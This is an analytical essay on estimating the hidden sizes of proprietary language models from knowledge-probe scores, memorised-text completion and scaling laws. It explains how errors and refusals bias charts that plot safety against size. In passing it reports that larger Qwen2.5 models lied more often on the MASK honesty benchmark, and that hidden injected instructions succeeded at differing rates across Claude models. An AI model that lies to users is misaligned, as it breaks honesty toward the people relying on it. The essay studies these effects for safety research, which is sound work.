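GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions, which gives about 4,700 billion parameters. The table shows this and three other estimates, with 90% prediction intervals.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 584 billion | 183 billion to 1.9 trillion |
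| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

The intervals extend about threefold in either direction, so these figures can't show whether GPT-5.5 is larger than Claude Fable 5. As a check, Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. Estimates above one trillion parameters are less certain, because only two calibration points lie in that range, and neither is Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model.

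The test's advantage over a capability index is that its scores hardly change over time for models of a given size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, and the 95% interval (−0.04 to +0.33) includes zero. Scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. A new model that does well on GPQA may therefore just have a better training recipe, while a new model that knows more obscure facts is probably larger.

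Still, the interval doesn't rule out a drift large enough to matter. At 0.33 points a month, a model's score would rise by 8 points in two years without any growth in size, and Li's formula would estimate the model to be more than three times as large.

Li also compared total and active parameters across 41 mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argue that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers the share of variation that a fitted line can explain. The gap is much smaller when measured by the typical error in predicted size, which in the first version of Li's paper was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with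 active ones.

### How the scoring changes the estimate

In the first version of the paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. The scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot on hard questions. The fitted line became flatter as a result, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

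Sturb and LawrenceC removed the floor at zero, along with 131 questions they found to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers. Their estimate for GPT-5.5 was 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They don't consider 1.5 trillion reliable either, and take the change as evidence that the method is sensitive to such choices. In reply, Li agreed that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" for now. The revised paper doesn't subtract points for wrong answers, and its estimate of 4.7 trillion lies between the other two.

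Without a penalty for wrong answers, however, a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on the revised test and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Li's formula converts these scores to estimates of 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li thinks most of the difference comes from refusals, provided the newer model knows at least as much as the older one.

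These refusals alone can create a trend on a safety chart. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which the paper attributes to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models. If both versions were the same size, but version 4.6 refused 80% of harmful requests and version 4.8 refused 90%, a chart using these estimates would show refusals falling by more than 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

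A penalty for wrong answers would favour models that refuse over models that guess, but which model appears larger depends on the size of the penalty. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 appears four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 (2.2 trillion parameters compared with 538 billion). With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, both are estimated at 1.2 trillion. With two points, Opus 4.7 appears slightly larger. The line fits the open-weight models almost equally well in all three cases, so the fit can't be used to determine which penalty is right for the proprietary models.

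### Estimating size from memorised texts

Nikolić avoids most of this problem by asking models to complete famous texts, which they have little reason to refuse. The test uses 37 texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model gets 4 to 24 words from a random place in a text and has to give the next word. Larger models get more words right because they have memorised more of the text.

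Nikolić measured accuracy for each text at six lengths, both as it stands and relative to the model's accuracy on four obscure texts. This gives 444 numbers per model. Principal component analysis then reduces them to a single number, *z*. Across 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size in billions follows

*N* = 41.18 × e^(0.62 × *z*)

with 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size explained. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two. Nikolić therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound. A second test compares the model with each dense model text by text, and takes the size of the largest one that it clearly beats. The final lower bound is the higher of the two results.

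The method assumes that the famous texts appeared about equally often in each model's training. This has some support, because the order of the 37 texts from easiest to hardest to complete is largely the same across models. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. The method also assumes that size affects memorisation more than any other difference between models does. Heavy fine-tuning on code could break this assumption, as could training a model not to repeat books.

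For 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, all the lower bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters and a lower bound of 111 billion. Qwen3 235B has less than a quarter as many parameters but almost the same bound (104 billion). A chart that used the bounds as sizes would show these two models as about the same size.

Nikolić found lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Nikolić's and Li's methods can disagree even on whether a developer's newer model is larger than its older one. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's lower bound rises from 35 to 49 billion, while Li's scores imply a fall from about 78 to 28 billion. More refusals by the newer model would explain the difference.

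Nikolić's method is also limited to models whose reasoning researchers can switch off, because a model that reasons first may work out the next word instead of remembering it. Nikolić therefore had to leave out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models, which are among those safety researchers most want to compare.

### Converting capability into training compute

A researcher who can't estimate parameters might try to estimate training compute from capability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides a framework for this. Researchers usually establish scaling laws by training models at different scales, which is expensive. The paper instead uses about 100 public models from many families.

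These families get very different amounts of capability from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues assume that they differ only in this efficiency, and that a few underlying capabilities then determine how well any model does on a task. In a simplified version with one capability score *S*, a model from family *f* with training compute *C* follows

*S* = *a*_f + *b*_f × log₁₀(*C*)

ln( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *α* + *β* × *S*

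*P* is the model's success rate on the task. Each model family has its own *a*_f and *b*_f, while *α* and *β* are the same for all models. The second equation doesn't contain compute, so researchers can use it for proprietary models. Ruan and colleagues report that they could use simpler benchmarks to predict precisely how well models such as GPT-4 perform as agents.

To recover compute, a researcher has to solve the first equation:

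log₁₀(*C*) = (*S* − *a*_f) / *b*_f

This requires *a*_f and *b*_f for that family. Finding them takes at least two models with different scores and known compute, and the developer of a proprietary family may not have disclosed the compute used for any of its models.

The researcher could borrow the values from an open-weight family. If that family follows *S* = log₁₀(*C*) − 22 and a proprietary model has a score of 3, the formula gives 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the compute the open-weight developer would have needed to reach that score. If the proprietary developer's recipe is three times as efficient, the true figure is 3.3 × 10²⁴. Borrowing the values also adds no information, because every model keeps its place relative to the others, so the chart still plots safety against capability even though its axis is labelled in FLOP.

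One known compute figure helps a little. Suppose a developer discloses that a model that scored 2.5 took 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer's next model scores 3.5. The new model took 10²⁵ FLOP if *b*_f is 1, 1.8 × 10²⁵ if it is 0.8, and 6.3 × 10²⁴ if it is 1.25.

That calculation also assumes the developer used the same recipe for both models, and a shared brand name is weak evidence of this. Li compared the wrong answers that models give to obscure questions. Models that share parameters often make up the same wrong answer, while independently trained ones almost never do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same answer to 56% of the questions that both got wrong. But in each update from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the new and old models agreed less than 10% of the time. These percentages come from small numbers of questions, but they suggest that OpenAI retrained its models between updates and could have changed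 the recipe each time.

Even an exact training compute figure wouldn't be enough to work out a model's size. By the usual rule of thumb, 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 300 billion on under 6 trillion.

### Comparing models released together

Developers often release a flagship together with smaller, cheaper models. Comparing models within such a release holds the date fixed, and probably much of the training data and methods too. A researcher with data on several releases can give each release its own intercept, just as each developer can be given one.

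Researchers first need to rank the models by size. For OpenAI's models, the names, knowledge scores and memorised texts all give the same order. Sizes in the table are in billions of parameters. The third column gives sizes calculated from each score with Li's formula, and the last gives Nikolić's estimates before halving. Nikolić's estimates are unreliable as absolute sizes if the models use a mixture of experts.

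| Model | Li's score | Size implied by Li's score | Nikolić's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2,200 | 122 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.1% | 500 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 53.6% | 71 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1,100 | 163 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 340 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 40.0% | 10 | 4 |

Li's and Nikolić's estimates of absolute size differ by up to a factor of 24, but their ratios between models in the same release are closer. GPT-4.1 is about 30 times as large as GPT-4.1 nano by Li's scores and 17 times by Nikolić's estimates. If GPT-4.1's refusal rate on harmful requests were 10 percentage points higher than nano's, the slope would be 6.7 points per tenfold increase in size using Li's ratio and 8.1 using Nikolić's. So comparing models within a release can give a usable slope even when their sizes are secret.

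But size estimates can also rank models in the wrong order. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4 Flash has 284 billion. With reasoning off, Li's method estimates Pro at 181 billion and Flash at 1.5 trillion. With reasoning on, it gets the order right. A researcher who didn't know the true sizes and tested the models only with reasoning off would have got the direction of the trend wrong.

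Even if the order is right, the smaller model may differ from the flagship in more than size. If the developer distilled it from a larger model, it may have picked up some of that model's safety behaviour. Suppose a small and a large model, trained separately, would refuse 70% and 90% of harmful requests. If distillation closes half the gap, the small model refuses 80%, and the slope is half as steep. A flat line could therefore mean that size has no effect or that distillation hid the effect.

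Developers may also give their flagship more safety training because it could cause the most harm. That extra training, rather than size, could explain why hidden instructions worked less often against Claude Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Comparing models that seem to be the same size can show how much safety scores differ for reasons other than size. Li's comparison of wrong answers suggests that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro share their parameters, and Pro answered only about one percentage point more of the knowledge questions. If two such models differ by 8 points on a safety test, the cause is probably longer reasoning or different post-training. An 8-point gap between the flagship and the mini model would then be poor evidence for an effect of size.

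### Using open-weight families as a reference

Researchers can measure the relation between size and safety directly in open-weight families and then assume it holds for proprietary models. For example, among the seven Qwen2.5 models tested on the honesty benchmark MASK, the share of lies among clear answers rose from 49% for the smallest model to 68% for the largest.

A line fitted to all seven results rises by about 9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 13. The trend is fairly clear because all seven models belong to one generation from one developer. It isn't a pure effect of size, because Alibaba may have adjusted the post-training for each model.

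The level of the Qwen line doesn't carry over to other developers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% for honesty on MASK, which counts every answer without a lie as honest. By that definition, Qwen2.5 72B scores about 51%, which is 37 points lower, although the two models are within a factor of two in total size. Predicting a proprietary model's honesty from the Qwen line and its size alone could produce an error at least that large.

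The slope might carry over even if the level doesn't, but there is reason to doubt that too. In the study of user pushback, the Llama and Qwen families shifted in opposite directions. The direction can also depend on the safety measure. In PropensityBench, the larger of the two Llama 3.1 models was safer.

To justify using an open-weight slope for a proprietary family, researchers would need to run the same test on several open-weight families and find similar slopes. They could then leave out one family at a time and check how well the others predict its slope. Suppose five families have slopes of 9, 4, −2, 6 and 1 points per tenfold increase in size, all measured without error. The average is 3.6, but if the slopes follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth family runs from about −9 to 17, so researchers couldn't tell whether safety in the sixth would rise or fall with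 size.

The best reference for a proprietary model is probably its developer's own open-weight models. OpenAI has published gpt-oss in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 ranges from 270 million to 27 billion. These models may share data and safety methods with their developers' proprietary ones, which makes it more plausible that safety changes with size at a similar rate in both. But the proprietary models may have trillions of parameters, far outside the open-weight range. Researchers would also have to test the proprietary models without separate filters, or run the open-weight ones with similar filters.

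### What a threefold error does to a slope

Suppose a researcher uses estimated sizes anyway. If the errors are random, they flatten the fitted line. With size measured in powers of ten,

measured slope = true slope × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance of the true sizes and *E* is the variance of the errors. For models spread evenly over a tenfold range, *V* is 1/12, or about 0.083. If 90% of the estimates are within a factor of three of the true size and the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is

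log₁₀(3) / 1.645 ≈ 0.29

so *E* is about 0.084. The errors vary as much as the sizes themselves, and the measured slope is only half the true one. The loss is smaller if the models cover a wider range.

| Range of true sizes | Share of the slope that remains | Measured slope if the true one is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 50% | 5 points |
| Hundredfold | 80% | 8 points |
| Thousandfold | 90% | 9 points |

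Including small models therefore helps. But the leading proprietary models may well be within a factor of ten of each other in size, and in that range their order is uncertain too. If one model is twice as large as another, estimates with this error rank them wrongly nearly a quarter of the time.

If errors in the estimated sizes halve the measured slope, a researcher who knows how large those errors are can correct for them by doubling the slope, but this also doubles the uncertainty. Suppose the refusal rates of 20 models rise by 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, and other differences between the models add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. With the true sizes, a typical 95% interval for the slope runs from about 2 to 18 points. With the estimated sizes, it runs from −1 to 11, or from −3 to 23 after the correction. Both of these intervals include zero, so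 the researcher can't detect an effect that would have been detectable if the developers had published the sizes.

The correction works only if the errors have nothing to do with safety. Suppose that size has no effect on refusals, but models with more safety training refuse more often and also look smaller on a knowledge test. If the correlation between refusal rate and the error in estimated size is −0.5, the measured slope is

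−0.5 × 0.29 × 5 / (0.083 + 0.084) ≈ −4.3

The chart then shows refusals falling by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Adding more models would make the estimate of this slope more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.
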